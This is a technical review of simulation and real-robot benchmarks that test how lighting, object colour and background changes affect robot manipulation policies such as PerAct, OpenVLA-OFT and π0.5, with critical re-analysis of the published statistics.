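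THE COLOSSEUM does not vary the direction of light, so it cannot support the claim that policies fail when light comes from a new direction. It gives mild evidence against the claim that they fully tolerate color shifts. Changing only the color and brightness of the light lowered PerAct's score by 5.4 points and RVT's by 9.6, even though both models also received unaltered depth. However, both had learned about color only from demonstrations under one kind of light, so a policy with a pretrained encoder might behave differently.

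### Do 3D models tolerate appearance changes better?

Pumacay and colleagues concluded that the 3D models were better at the tasks and also lost a smaller share of their success under the changes. The first conclusion is clearly right, since the 2D models R3M-MLP and MVP-MLP averaged only 2.9% and 3.4% success in unchanged scenes, or roughly 15 successes per 500 rollouts.

These policies succeeded too rarely to show whether light color or object color affects them more. MVP-MLP's average success rate fell from 3.4% to 1.6% under new light, a relative loss of more than half. The difference is nine successes, eight of them from one task, closing a box. R3M-MLP has no published result under new light for that task, which accounted for more than half of its successes before the change. On the other 19 tasks, its successes fell from about six or seven to five.

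The 2D models also differed from the 3D models in more than their lack of depth. They used fixed encoders and had about 3 million trainable parameters, compared with 33 to 36 million in the 3D models. A fair test of depth would train the same architecture with and without it.

PerAct and RVT convert camera images into a fixed 3D layout before processing them, so moving the camera changes the model's input very little. This advantage of 3D input doesn't extend to color changes, because the color of every cell or point goes directly into the model.

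VoxPoser was fairly stable, but it could do only two of the 20 tasks. It slid a block to a target in 76% of rollouts in the original scene, 72% with a new block color and 60% under new light. Pumacay and colleagues labeled the objects with their names by hand, which may have made recolored objects easier to recognize.

### Printed objects and a colored spotlight

To check the simulator, Pumacay and colleagues rebuilt four of the tasks with a real arm of the same type: placing a square ring on a peg, sliding a block to a target, scooping up a cube with a spatula, and setting up a chess piece. They 3D-printed the objects and used one camera to record color and depth from the front. They trained PerAct on five human demonstrations per task and trained a second PerAct in simulation on the same four tasks. They tested both models in three runs of ten rollouts under each condition.

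For most changes, the team used two physical variants. They printed the objects in red and blue, and bought two sets of table mats or wallpaper. They tested lighting with a color-changing spotlight.

Changing the color of the handled object reduced success on the real robot by 82.6%, while changing its size increased success by 4.34%. Both percentages fit a baseline of 23 successes, or a multiple of 23, falling to 4 with the new color and rising to 24 with the new size. The loss from the color change is far larger than chance would explain, and much larger than PerAct's 30% relative loss across the 20 simulated tasks. Five demonstrations with an object of one color give a model little evidence that color doesn't matter, and Pumacay and colleagues observed that the model often predicted the wrong position and angle for grasping the recolored object.

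The real spotlight adds colored light from one side, casts its own shadows and leaves any other light in the room unchanged. The simulator tints all the light equally and adds no shadows. Similar success rates in the two tests therefore wouldn't show that the policy failed for the same reason in both.

### What R² = 0.614 supports

Pumacay and colleagues then asked how well success in simulation predicts success on the robot. For each kind of change they plotted one against the other, with the success rate of a run on a task as a data point, and fitted a straight line. The quality of the fit is

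$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

where $y_i$ is a real success rate, $\hat y_i$ is the line's prediction from the simulated rate, and $\bar y$ is the average real rate. A value of 1 means that the line predicts perfectly, and 0 means that it does no better than always guessing the average.

The R² between simulated and real-world results was between 0.74 and 0.94 for light color, table color, wall texture, distractors and the three changes to the receiver object, with table color the highest. It was between 0.46 and 0.52 for the color of the handled object, table texture and camera position. Pumacay and colleagues report an average of 0.614.

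Four tasks with three runs each give at most 12 points per change. An R² of 0.614 from 12 independent points would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.15 to 0.88, but these points aren't independent, because runs of the same task tend to resemble each other.

A bigger problem is that a high R² mainly shows that tasks which are easy in the simulator are also easy on the robot, because the points for one change differ mainly in the task. Suppose new light lowered success by 5 points on every task in simulation and by 40 points in reality. R² would be 1, even though the simulator badly underestimated the effect of light. The fit can also be weak when the simulator correctly shows that a change is harmful. Object color had one of the weaker fits, yet it seriously hurt performance in both settings.

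In a smaller comparison in the same paper, Pumacay and colleagues tested the block-sliding task under combinations of their artificial changes and in three realistic scenes: a workbench, a dining table and a desk in a study. They ran five trials of ten rollouts for each and reported strong correlations for two of the three pairs, with R² values of 0.75 and 0.83. R² doesn't show the sign of a correlation, and the published success rates give correlations of about −0.87 and −0.91. Trials with higher success in one setting tended to have lower success in the other, so the results don't support the claimed match. Pairing the trials also makes little sense, because nothing connects the third trial on the workbench with the third trial under artificial changes.

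In that comparison, the policy succeeded on average in 24%, 64% and 36% of rollouts under the benchmark's combinations and in 12%, 46% and 20% in the matching realistic scenes, so the artificial changes were, if anything, too easy.

The best evidence that the simulator gets appearance roughly right is that the success rates of the simulated and real PerAct models differed by less than 5 percentage points under each of five changes: new light color, table color, table texture, object texture and added distractors. This supports using the simulator to find out which changes are likely to hurt PerAct on these four tasks. It is much weaker support for using the simulator to predict how other policies will perform under different lighting.

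### Colosseum V2 and a current VLA

*COLOSSEUM V2* (Morgan, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea in ManiSkill, a faster simulator. It has 28 tasks, 16 for one arm and 12 for two, with 200 rollouts for each combination of task and change, eight times as many as in 2024. Eleven of the changes are visual, including the 2024 changes of light, table and object color and an added one that gives the background a plain new color.

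They tested only one VLA, π0.5, and compared it with ACT, a much smaller policy that predicts a short sequence of movements at a time and had no pretraining on images. Both learned from 100 unchanged demonstrations per task.

| Policy and setup | Average success, no change | Average loss under visual changes |
|---|---|---|
| ACT, one arm | 29% | 28.6% |
| ACT, two arms | 45% | 29.1% |
| π0.5, one arm | 21% | 7.7% |
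| π0.5, two arms | 13% | 9.9% |

The losses are probably relative, though the paper is inconsistent about this. It reports that π0.5 loses 51.4% on the two-arm tasks when the objects start in new positions, and a policy that averages 13% could hardly lose that many percentage points.

On that reading, π0.5 kept more than 90% of its successes when the scene looked different, while ACT lost more than a quarter. Morgan and colleagues suggest that the reason is π0.5's vision encoder, which was trained on web images and has about 400 million parameters, compared with about 11 million in ACT's. This is plausible, and the result is more encouraging for pretraining than those from the small policies in Factor World. But π0.5 and ACT differ in almost everything else, including training length and batch size.

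π0.5 was less sensitive than ACT but was not the better policy. Applying each policy's average loss to its starting success rate gives about 20% for both on one-arm tasks in changed scenes. On two-arm tasks, ACT would succeed in about 32% of rollouts and π0.5 in about 12%. These figures are rough because the averages exclude tasks on which a policy started below 10%.

It is unclear whether the 2024 ranking holds for VLAs, because Morgan and colleagues discuss the visual changes as a group and don't rank light against object, table or background color in their text. Their averages show that color and light together are a much smaller problem for π0.5 than for ACT, but an average loss of 8% could still come mostly from one change, such as a moved camera. A test that reports each factor is needed before applying the 2024 ranking to VLAs.

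Morgan and colleagues also improved the check against a real robot by testing whether changes that hurt in simulation also hurt in reality. They trained ACT on three real tasks and, for each task, compared simulated and real success rates across changes that included object color, light color and background color. The fits averaged R² = 0.798, and the changes ranked in almost the same order in both settings. In a revised version with five tasks, the fit over 35 pairs of success rates was weaker, at R² = 0.49. The simulator seems to predict which changes are worse reasonably well, but actual success rates poorly. All of this real-robot evidence concerns ACT, so it doesn't confirm the small losses of π0.5.

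### When the instruction names the color

In most of the experiments above, the object's color was incidental. A policy told to "open the drawer" should act the same way whether the drawer is brown or green. In "pick up the red cup," however, the color identifies the target, and a policy that ignores it can grasp the wrong cup. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) separates visual generalization from semantic generalization, which concerns meaning. Incidental color is a visual matter, but a named color involves both kinds because the policy has to connect a word with what it sees.

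THE COLOSSEUM mostly tests incidental color, but at least two of its tasks name a color in the instruction. In one, the robot has to stack the cups on the cup of a given color, and in another it has to put the square ring on the peg of a given color. Both 3D models almost always failed these two tasks even without any change, so the tasks have little effect on the averages. The drops of 10.5 and 17.6 points for object color therefore come almost entirely from incidental color.

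*LIBERO-X* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a newer benchmark that focuses on named attributes. It includes 2,520 human demonstrations collected in simulated kitchens and studies, with about six tasks in each scene. One table may hold a red, a green and a yellow bowl, and the instruction asks for one of them, so the policy cannot simply memorize a movement for each scene. The paper reports tests of five VLAs at five levels of difficulty, each adding to the one before.

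The fourth level changes the color, texture and size of objects. It also brings in kinds of object that were not in the training data, and look-alikes of the target. By then the objects have already moved and swapped places, so the fair comparison is with level three:

| Policy | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 4, unfamiliar objects | Level 4, look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 8.8% | 6.4% | 0.8% | 8.6% |
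| π0 | 11.0% | 7.6% | 1.1% | 9.6% |
| X-VLA | 10.3% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 7.5% |
| GR00T-N1.5 | 18.7% | 13.3% | 2.1% | 16.9% |
| π0.5 | 36.0% | 24.1% | 7.2% | 28.9% |

On average the policies lost 5.5 points, or about a third of their remaining successes. Most of that loss seems to come from the unfamiliar objects. With look-alikes, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as at level three, and the others lost between 1 and 7 points.

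None of this isolates color, because texture and size change along with it, and the instruction can change too. In one example, a request for the orange book becomes a request for a navy speckled one. If the policy fails, it may not have recognized the new book, or it may not have connected "navy speckled" with what it saw. Wang and colleagues attribute the low rates on unfamiliar objects to a weak link between the pretrained model's knowledge and the control policy, a problem that involves language as much as vision.

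A test with incidental colors can also make a policy look better than it is. *Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts* describes high-scoring VLAs that keep acting the same way when the meaning of the task changes, yet fail after trivial changes to the scene. A policy that has memorized where to reach will succeed with a repainted bowl because it ignores the bowl's color. To expose this, the experimenter has to keep the colors the same, swap the positions of the red and green bowls, and ask for the red one.

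## LIBERO-Plus: lighting and background tests on ten VLA models

A policy that has memorized where to reach can seem unaffected by changes in light and background, just as it can with object color. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten openly available VLAs for both memorized reaching and insensitivity to light and background. It altered LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, in seven ways: light, background, third-person camera position, the robot arm's starting pose, object layout, the wording of the instruction, and image noise.

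LIBERO has 40 test tasks in four suites: Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. For each kind of change, Fei and colleagues generated 2,000 altered versions, 500 per suite. If each model attempted every version once, chance would move a success rate by about 2 percentage points either way. All the versions are variants of the same 40 tasks, however, so this margin understates the uncertainty about performance on other tasks. *DIVA* (2026) describes the benchmark's official protocol, in which a policy trains only on the unaltered LIBERO demonstrations.

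### How the benchmark changes light and background

The lighting test has four settings. "Diffuse" sets the color and strength of the light that surfaces scatter evenly ($\ell_c$ in the image formula). "Direction" rotates the scene's parallel light source, which changes the shading and moves the shadows. "Specular" sets the strength of the highlights, and "shadows" turns the shadows of the arm and objects on or off.

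Only the direction setting resembles moving a lamp. Switching off shadows has no real-world counterpart, because surfaces keep their shading but nothing blocks the light. LIBERO also lacks soft shadows and proper highlights, as Zhu and colleagues found, so the shadow and highlight settings are cruder than the effects they imitate.

The supplement to the 2026 conference version of *LIBERO-Plus* shows seven example scenes with their settings. All seven change the diffuse light. The three that also change the light's direction change its specular strength too. If the full test set resembles these examples, even results for every scene would not cleanly separate the effect of direction from the effects of the other two.

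The background test has two parts. "Scene theme" changes the textures of the surroundings, for instance from a painted wall to brick, drawing on 950 textures. "Surface appearance" changes the texture of the tabletop or floor where the robot works. Fei and colleagues report one score for both. On Factor World's real robot, patterned paper lowered the score by 39 points on the cabinet top and by 3 on the wall, so the two parts of this test may also differ in a way the combined score doesn't show.

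### Ten models, two columns

Several of the models are variants of OpenVLA or π0. OpenVLA-OFT is a retrained OpenVLA that adds a wrist camera and predicts several movements at once as continuous numbers. OpenVLA-OFT_w has no wrist camera. OpenVLA-OFT_m was trained on all four suites together, whereas the standard version has a separately trained model for each suite. RIPT-VLA is OpenVLA-OFT with added reinforcement learning, and π0-FAST is a version of π0 that compresses action sequences into tokens. Nora and WorldVLA use only a third-person camera, like the original OpenVLA.

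| Model | Original | New light | Drop (points) | New background | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 4.4% | 72.1 | 25.3% | 51.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 85.8% | 11.3 | 92.4% | 4.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT_w | 95.3% | 68.2% | 27.1 | 92.5% | 2.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT_m | 97.6% | 91.6% | 6.0 | 83.6% | 14.0 |
| π0 | 94.2% | 79.6% | 14.6 | 78.5% | 15.7 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 73.0% | 12.5 | 67.7% | 17.8 |
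| Nora | 87.9% | 31.0% | 56.9 | 50.5% | 37.4 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1% | 29.4% | 49.7 | 14.5% | 64.6 |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 59.1% | 36.1 | 80.0% | 15.2 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5% | 87.9% | 9.6 | 90.4% | 7.1 |

New lighting lowered success rates by an average of 29.6 percentage points, and new backgrounds lowered them by 23.1. Moving the camera or changing the arm's starting pose lowered them by about 60 points each, so lighting and background were among the milder changes in LIBERO-Plus. By contrast, THE COLOSSEUM (Pumacay et al.) listed lighting among the most harmful changes.

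Losses varied widely between models, so the averages are poor estimates for any one model. Under new light, OpenVLA lost 72.1 points and OpenVLA-OFT_m lost 6.0. Six of the ten models lost more under new light than with a new background, and the other four lost less.

Lighting changes were harder than background changes for OpenVLA-OFT, but the reverse was true for OpenVLA-OFT_m, which has the same architecture and cameras. The two models differ mainly in whether they were trained on the suites separately or together. Whether lighting or background changes are harder therefore depends partly on how a model was trained, even when the tests are identical.

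The conference version adds a small real-robot test of picking up cookies. Success fell from 66.7% in the original scene to 60%, 20% and 0% at three increasing levels of background change, averaging 26.7% across the three. This average loss of 40 points tied with the loss from moving the camera as the largest in the test, although in simulation new backgrounds had the smallest average effect of the seven changes. The rates are consistent with only five rollouts per level, or 4 successes in 15, so the size of the loss is very uncertain. The real-robot test did not include lighting changes.

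### Does a wrist camera protect against new light?

Several models lose little performance when the lighting changes, which Fei and colleagues attribute to the wrist camera. They argue that the change mainly affects the third-person view, while the close-up wrist view stays fairly stable and provides "illumination-invariant" information about shape and position. They offer three pieces of evidence.

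The most direct test of the wrist camera's effect is the comparison between OpenVLA-OFT and a version without that camera. Removing it raises the lighting loss from 11.3 to 27.1 points but lowers the background loss from 4.7 to 2.8, so the wrist camera seems to help with lighting but not with backgrounds. The *LIBERO-Plus* project page attributes the models' stability under both changes to the wrist camera, but the background result contradicts this.

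OpenVLA-OFT_w also differs from OpenVLA-OFT in more than its missing camera. Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT_w, whereas OpenVLA-OFT is a published model. Comparing OpenVLA-OFT with OpenVLA-OFT_m shows that a different training run can change these losses by 5 to 9 points. The 15.8-point difference in lighting loss is larger, but part of it could still come from training.

Success rates for the individual suites show that almost all of the difference comes from one suite. They come from the final version of the benchmark, which has fewer altered scenes:

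| Suite, new light | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT_w (no wrist camera) |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.3% | 88.4% |
| Object | 73.7% | 85.9% |
| Goal | 93.9% | 85.3% |
| Long | 89.4% | 46.0% |
| All | 88.7% | 76.8% |

Under new lighting, OpenVLA-OFT_w, which has no wrist camera, did 12 points better on the Object suite than the model with one. The wrist camera's advantage is about 2 points over Spatial, Object and Goal together, and 43 points on Long. Long tasks alone don't explain OpenVLA-OFT_w's failure, because it succeeded in 90.7% of them with new backgrounds. Perhaps small errors in judging position under new light add up over a longer task, and the wrist camera lets the policy correct them. The wrist camera doesn't seem to protect against lighting changes in general, since it didn't help on the Object suite.

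The second piece of evidence is a blackout test in which Fei and colleagues replaced the third-person image with a black frame and left the wrist image unchanged. Three models that had lost only about 10 percentage points when the lighting changed still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of rollouts. With both images black, success fell to nearly zero.

This shows that the wrist view contains enough information for many of the tasks, but it doesn't show that new light leaves the wrist view unchanged. An experimenter could test that by relighting only the wrist image and then only the third-person image. If the explanation is correct, relighting only the wrist image should do little harm.

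Fei and colleagues write that OpenVLA, Nora and WorldVLA, which have no wrist camera, suffer drops "often exceeding 60 points". Of these three models, only OpenVLA lost more than 60 points in their table, with a drop of 72.1. Nora lost 56.9 and WorldVLA 49.7.

These losses are still much larger than the average of 10.8 points for OpenVLA-OFT, OpenVLA-OFT_m, RIPT-VLA and the two π0 models, which all use several camera views. But OpenVLA, Nora and WorldVLA also lost an average of 51 points with new backgrounds, compared with 12 for those five. Adding a wrist camera didn't make OpenVLA-OFT more robust to new backgrounds, so the three models must be fragile for other reasons too, which could account for much of their lighting loss. Under new light, the two groups' average losses differ by 49 points, while removing the wrist camera from OpenVLA-OFT accounts for at most 16.

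### What a close-up view provides

Wrist-camera images are not "invariant" to lighting, because a new color or direction of light changes an object's colors or shading in both camera views. Highlights shift more in the wrist view, and the gripper can cast a shadow on the object. LIBERO's simplified highlights and shadows probably make its wrist images steadier than real ones.

A wrist camera makes the object look much larger. A 5 cm cube is about 11 pixels wide in the overhead view described earlier, but would be about 65 pixels wide from a wrist camera 15 cm away with a 60-degree field of view. With that much detail, the policy may find the cube's outline even when its colors and shading have changed. The camera also moves with the gripper, so the object's position in the image directly shows how far the gripper has to move.

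Other experiments also show that policies depend heavily on the wrist camera in ordinary light. *When Does Cross-View Consistency Matter in Multi-View Appearance Augmentation* (2026) reports that blacking out the wrist camera lowered the success of policies trained on two or more views by 56.2 points, with a 90% interval of 43.7 to 65.7. Chen, Zha and colleagues (2026), in *FoveaVLA*, found that π0.5 gave almost all of its attention to the wrist image. It succeeded in 25 of 48 real-robot trials with a wrist camera, and in 12 of 48 when they trained it on two external cameras instead.

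Chen and colleagues then recovered the lost performance without putting a camera back on the wrist. They had the policy predict where the gripper would next interact with an object, then gave it enlarged crops of that region from the full-resolution external images. With two external color cameras and no depth, the success rate rose to 66.7%. A version that learned to predict the regions but never received the crops reached only 31.3%. Close-up detail therefore seems to matter more than having the camera on the wrist. Chen and colleagues didn't change the light in these tests, but their result suggests a way to test the wrist-camera explanation. If detail protects a policy from new light, enlarged crops from a fixed camera should protect it too.

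A wrist camera also does not guarantee robustness. Under new light, π0-FAST succeeded in only 37.0% of the Spatial tasks but 95.3% of the Goal tasks. On Spatial, it succeeded in 97.7% of tasks with new backgrounds and 87.2% with the third-person camera moved. UniVLA's success rate under new light also varied by suite, with 96.6% on Spatial and 25.6% on Object. The effect of new light seems to depend on the combination of model and scene, which an average over four suites hides.

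### Understanding the scene or remembering positions

A policy may still succeed in front of a new wall because it recognizes the target or because it has memorized where to reach. To distinguish these explanations, Fei and colleagues split their layout changes into added objects and moved targets. Adding objects made little difference to π0, π0-FAST, RIPT-VLA, UniVLA and WorldVLA, but moving the target lowered success sharply. They concluded that the models rely on memorized positions.

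*LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a separate test built on the same tasks, measured how far an object could be moved before the policy failed. Success fell to zero for both OpenVLA and π0 when the object was moved more than 0.2 units. The object looked exactly as it had in training, so an unfamiliar appearance did not cause the failure.

Fei and colleagues also changed the target named in the instruction. When they asked for the butter, OpenVLA-OFT still picked up the alphabet soup, the original target, and success on such tasks fell to nearly zero. The model largely ignored the instruction, but it may not have memorized the soup's position. It could have recognized the soup by its label and picked it up because soup was always the target in that scene. Moving the soup is the better test for memorized positions.

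Memorization can't be the whole explanation either. The policies almost always failed with both cameras blacked out, so they were not replaying a fixed motion without visual input. With new backgrounds, WorldVLA lost 64.6 points and OpenVLA lost 51.2, which would be odd if they needed only a memorized position. These models may select a memorized motion based on the general appearance of the scene, in which case a new wall or table could disrupt them without hiding the target.

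*RageVLA* (2026) describes a policy that receives a list of detected objects and their positions. To test whether the policy uses these positions, its developers gave each object the position of the next one on the list and left the camera images unchanged. Success on the unaltered Object suite fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, whereas a policy that only replayed memorized motions would have continued to succeed. This test is harder to run on most VLAs because they have no separate list of positions to alter.

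For most of the models in LIBERO-Plus, a small drop in performance when the background or lighting changes doesn't show that the policy understood the scene. If the objects are close to their training positions, a policy may need only a rough visual check before it reaches, and that check can still succeed when colors or shading change.

### Light and background combined with other changes

If policies rely on remembered positions, an appearance change should do more harm when the target also appears somewhere unfamiliar in the image. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT under pairs of changes, with 2,000 rollouts per condition. They measured the interaction with a covariance. In terms of success rates, it is

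$$\Delta = \frac{s_{11}s_{00} - s_{10}s_{01}}{(s_{00}+s_{10}+s_{01}+s_{11})^2}$$

where $s_{00}$ is the success rate with no change, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ are the rates with one change each, and $s_{11}$ is the rate with both. $\Delta$ is negative exactly when $s_{11}$ is below $s_{10}s_{01}/s_{00}$, the rate to expect if each change independently removes its own share of the successes.

In this experiment, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97.1% of rollouts under the original conditions, 82.1% under new light and 85.75% with new backgrounds. If the two changes acted independently, the expected success rate with both would be 0.821 × 0.8575 / 0.971, or 72.5%, but the observed rate was 67.1%. The table gives the same comparison for every pair that includes light or background, with the p-value from Fei and colleagues' chi-square test. The p-value is the probability of an interaction at least as strong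 as the one observed if the two changes were independent.

| Pair | Expected | Observed | Shortfall (points) | Published p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light and background | 72.5% | 67.10% | 5.4 | 0.12 |
| Light and layout | 60.7% | 57.20% | 3.5 | 0.27 |
| Light and camera position | 48.4% | 39.65% | 8.8 | 0.0005 |
| Light and starting pose | 33.1% | 29.65% | 3.4 | 0.09 |
| Light and image noise | 60.5% | 54.00% | 6.5 | 0.03 |
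| Background and layout | 63.4% | 57.00% | 6.4 | 0.04 |
| Background and camera position | 50.6% | 37.70% | 12.9 | below 0.0001 |
| Background and starting pose | 34.5% | 29.95% | 4.6 | 0.03 |
| Background and image noise | 63.1% | 51.05% | 12.1 | below 0.0001 |

Every pair did worse than expected. The interaction between light and background is probably real, although the published p-values don't rule out chance for three of the five pairs with light, including this one. The chi-square test behind those p-values is too cautious here because it uses only the numbers of successes and ignores how many rollouts produced them. With 2,000 independent rollouts per condition, the 5.4-point shortfall for light and background would have a margin of error of about 3 points.

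This result differs from Factor World's. By Factor World's measure, OpenVLA-OFT's result with light and background changed together is 18% below its result with light changed alone. Most of the pairs of changes that Factor World tested in simulation were within 6% of the harder change alone. Factor World's policies had practiced their tasks in scenes with varied textures and light. OpenVLA-OFT builds on a model pretrained on recordings from many robots, but it had learned the LIBERO tasks only in the standard scenes. This may explain the different results, though the policies and tasks also differed.

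A new background removed 12% of OpenVLA-OFT's successes with the camera in its usual place, and 34% of those that remained after the camera moved. For new light, the share rose from 15% to 31%. These results fit the idea that the policy memorized positions. When the target appears in an unfamiliar part of the image, the policy has to find it by its appearance, which the new light or background has altered. However, image noise, which moves nothing, raised the share lost to new backgrounds almost as much, to 29%. A simpler explanation is that any policy close to failing needs only a small additional problem to fail.

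### Leaving out easy tasks raised the lighting scores

Fei and colleagues cut the 14,000 altered scenes to 10,030 for the final benchmark. They removed scenes that all or most of the models had solved, then balanced the rest across the types of change. This left 1,142 of the 2,000 lighting scenes and 1,076 of the 2,000 background scenes.

As expected, removing the easy scenes lowered all ten models' scores under new camera positions, starting poses, layouts and instructions. But under new lighting and new backgrounds, all ten scored higher than on the full set. Under new lighting, their average rose from 61.0% to 67.1%, and Nora's score rose from 31.0% to 45.7%. With new backgrounds, the average rose from 67.5% to 71.6%.

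Removing easy scenes can't explain this. If OpenVLA-OFT had solved every lighting scene that Fei and colleagues removed, its score would have fallen from 85.8% to about 75%, but it rose to 88.7%.

The balancing step is a more likely cause. If one type of lighting change was especially hard and made up a large part of the original 2,000 scenes, reducing its share would raise every model's score, even after the easiest scenes were removed. Fei and colleagues don't report how many scenes of each type they started or ended with, so readers can't check this explanation or identify the hard type. If the explanation is right, a model's lighting score depends substantially on the test's mix of light color, direction, highlights and shadows, and the 29.6-point average loss applies to one particular mix.

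### Fine-tuning on altered scenes

Fei and colleagues also tested whether training on varied scenes helps. They replayed LIBERO's recorded actions in scenes with added objects, noise, and new lighting, backgrounds, camera positions and instructions, and kept the successful runs, more than 20,000 in total. A simulator can render the same motion under any light, which is much harder with recordings from a real robot. They then continued training OpenVLA-OFT on this data and compared the resulting model with OpenVLA-OFT_m.

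The overall score rose from 67.9% to 79.5%, mostly because success with new camera positions rose by 37.2 points. The lighting score rose from 92.7% to 94.9%, and the background score from 91.0% to 93.9%. These gains are small partly because both scores were already above 90%. The additional training removed roughly 30% of the remaining failures in both the lighting and background tests.

Most of the lighting gain came from the Goal suite, where success rose from 87.8% to 96.8%. Spatial and Object were already at 100%. Success on Long, where the fine-tuned model still failed most often, rose only from 82.1% to 83.2%. These results don't show how much the relit scenes contributed, because the model trained on all the changes at once.

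### Direction on its own, and newer models

Neither the 2025 paper nor the supplement to the conference version reports separate success rates for light color, direction, highlights and shadows. The only published evidence on direction is a few failure examples, in which Fei and colleagues attribute a misplaced grasp to shadows from a light source in a new position. These examples don't show how often this failure occurs, or whether changing the light's color would cause it less often.

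Later papers divide the benchmark's results in other ways. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) and *Geometric Action Model for Robot Policy Learning* (2026) give scores by suite and by difficulty level. *SAFECAST* (2026) built three lighting conditions of its own for the Spatial suite, but each changes the light's color, position and direction together. LIBERO-Plus therefore can't show whether VLAs perform better under new light colors than under new light directions, even though its scenes include both.

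Newer policies have raised the overall score much more than the lighting score. *ΔWAM* (2026) describes a policy that combines action prediction with a model of how the scene will change. The policy scored 87.8% overall, about 2 points above π0.5 and 18 above OpenVLA-OFT in the original study. Under new lighting it scored 86.8%, slightly below OpenVLA-OFT's 88.7%. Its largest gain over OpenVLA-OFT was with new starting poses, where it scored 96.2% compared with 31.9%. It scored only 58.4% with new layouts, so moved objects remain a problem.

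In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) changed the scene while the robot was reaching for an object, and tested fourteen recent policies with and without the change. Moving the target or its destination lowered scores by an average of 34 points, and a group of appearance and clutter changes lowered them by about 6. This group appears to consist of new light, a new visual theme and extra objects, because the published averages add up only that way, so the drop from light alone could be larger or smaller than 6 points. The change also came just before the grasp, when the policy had already located the object under the old light, so lighting that is different from the start is probably a harder test.

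In a different simulator, *RoboLab* (2026) reports even smaller effects. Its models succeeded in 90 to 100% of rollouts across changes in shadows, color temperature and light intensity, which varied by a factor of 500. The shadow test used a strong directional light, so the result is some evidence that policies don't generally fail when light comes from a new direction. The same models were sensitive to small shifts of the wrist camera but tolerated larger shifts of the external camera, which suggests that they too relied mainly on the wrist camera.

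## VLATest and Eva-VLA: random and worst-case lighting in simulation

RoboLab's models mostly kept working across a 500-fold range of light intensity. *VLATest* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025; preprint 2024), an earlier simulation study, found much larger losses in performance over a similar range, in older policies. It generated random scenes for seven policies, then multiplied the light's intensity by a random factor without changing its color or direction.

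### Retesting only the scenes that passed

The study has four tasks: picking up an object, moving one object near another, putting one on another, and putting one into another. Wang and colleagues generated 1,000 scenes per task with random object positions and up to three extra objects, and each policy attempted each scene once. The policies' average success rates on the four tasks were 12.8%, 6.0%, 1.2% and 0.5%, for a total of 1,434 successes in 28,000 attempts.

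Wang and colleagues repeated only those 1,434 attempts, three times each, with the light intensity multiplied by a factor α. They drew α between 1 and 20 to brighten the scene, or between 1/20 and 1 to dim it, and checked that people could still recognize the images at both extremes. On average, 61.3% of the attempts succeeded again.

The seven policies date from December 2022 to June 2024, and newer ones have superseded all of them. Three are saved versions of RT-1, taken after about 1,000, 58,000 and 400,000 training steps, and RT-1-X is a version trained on data from several kinds of robot. Octo-small and Octo-base are small policies that generate actions by diffusion. OpenVLA is the only large one, and OpenVLA-OFT has since replaced it. The counts of repeated successes below are averages over the three reruns:

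| Policy | Passed at first | Passed again | Picking up | Moving near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1, 1k steps | 21 | 70.0% | 0.7 of 7 | 14 of 14 |
| RT-1, 58k steps | 391 | 64.2% | 142 of 282 | 109 of 109 |
| RT-1, 400k steps | 444 | 58.8% | 163 of 344 | 92 of 94 |
| RT-1-X | 279 | 56.6% | 77.3 of 195 | 57 of 58 |
| Octo-small | 54 | 17.2% | 0 of 8 | 2.3 of 15 |
| Octo-base | 28 | 19.3% | – | 1.7 of 6 |
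| OpenVLA | 217 | 82.5% | 21 of 59 | 127 of 127 |
| All | 1,434 | 61.3% | 404 of 895 | 403 of 423 |

Two of these rates differ from the published ones, 51.1% for the 58k version of RT-1 and 77.9% for OpenVLA, because the paper adds up the counts for those two policies incorrectly.

The counts for each task don't support Wang and colleagues' claim that OpenVLA is the most robust of the seven models, or their suggestion that its pretrained vision encoders are the reason. In picking up objects, OpenVLA repeated only 36% of its successes, compared with 50% for the 58k version of RT-1, 47% for the 400k version and 40% for RT-1-X. Its overall rate is high because more than half of its original successes came from moving objects near each other, a task in which every RT-1 version also repeated nearly all of its successes.

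### Losses that need no change in light

A policy can fail a scene it has just passed even if the light stays the same. Suppose a policy has a 90% chance of success in each of 50 easy scenes and a 10% chance in each of 50 hard ones. It will pass about 45 easy scenes and 5 hard ones. If an experimenter reruns only the scenes it passed, with the same light, it will pass about 41 of the 50, an apparent 18% drop due to chance.

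In general, if $p_i$ is the chance of success in scene $i$ under the default light, the expected share of passed scenes that pass again under that same light is

$$R = \frac{\sum_i p_i^2}{\sum_i p_i}$$

$R$ equals 1 only if the policy always passes every scene that it can pass at all. Retesting this way also excludes scenes that the policy failed at first but might have passed under different lighting. The result can therefore only fall from 100%, and it isn't comparable with the success rates in THE COLOSSEUM or LIBERO-Plus, where some policies did better on some tasks after a change.

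Measuring this effect would require rerunning the passed scenes under the default light. Wang and colleagues report no such rerun and list the single run per scene as a limitation. Success fell even when they dimmed the light by less than 10%. They interpret this as sensitivity to light, but such a small change lowers a pixel value of 200 only to about 191, so variation between runs may explain much of the drop.

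Outside the pick-up task, OpenVLA passed 158 scenes under the default light and then passed all of them in each of three reruns, for 474 successes with no failures. Its results in those tasks must therefore vary very little between runs. If the variation between runs is also small in the pick-up task, most of the loss there is a real effect of the light. The same argument applies to RT-1.

It does not apply to Octo. In the same three tasks, the two Octo models repeated only about a fifth of their successes. Octo starts each action from random noise, so two runs of the same scene can differ, while RT-1 and OpenVLA normally choose the most likely movement. Octo's success rate was also 2.2% or less on every task, so many of its successes may have been luck, and its low scores are weak evidence that it is sensitive to light.

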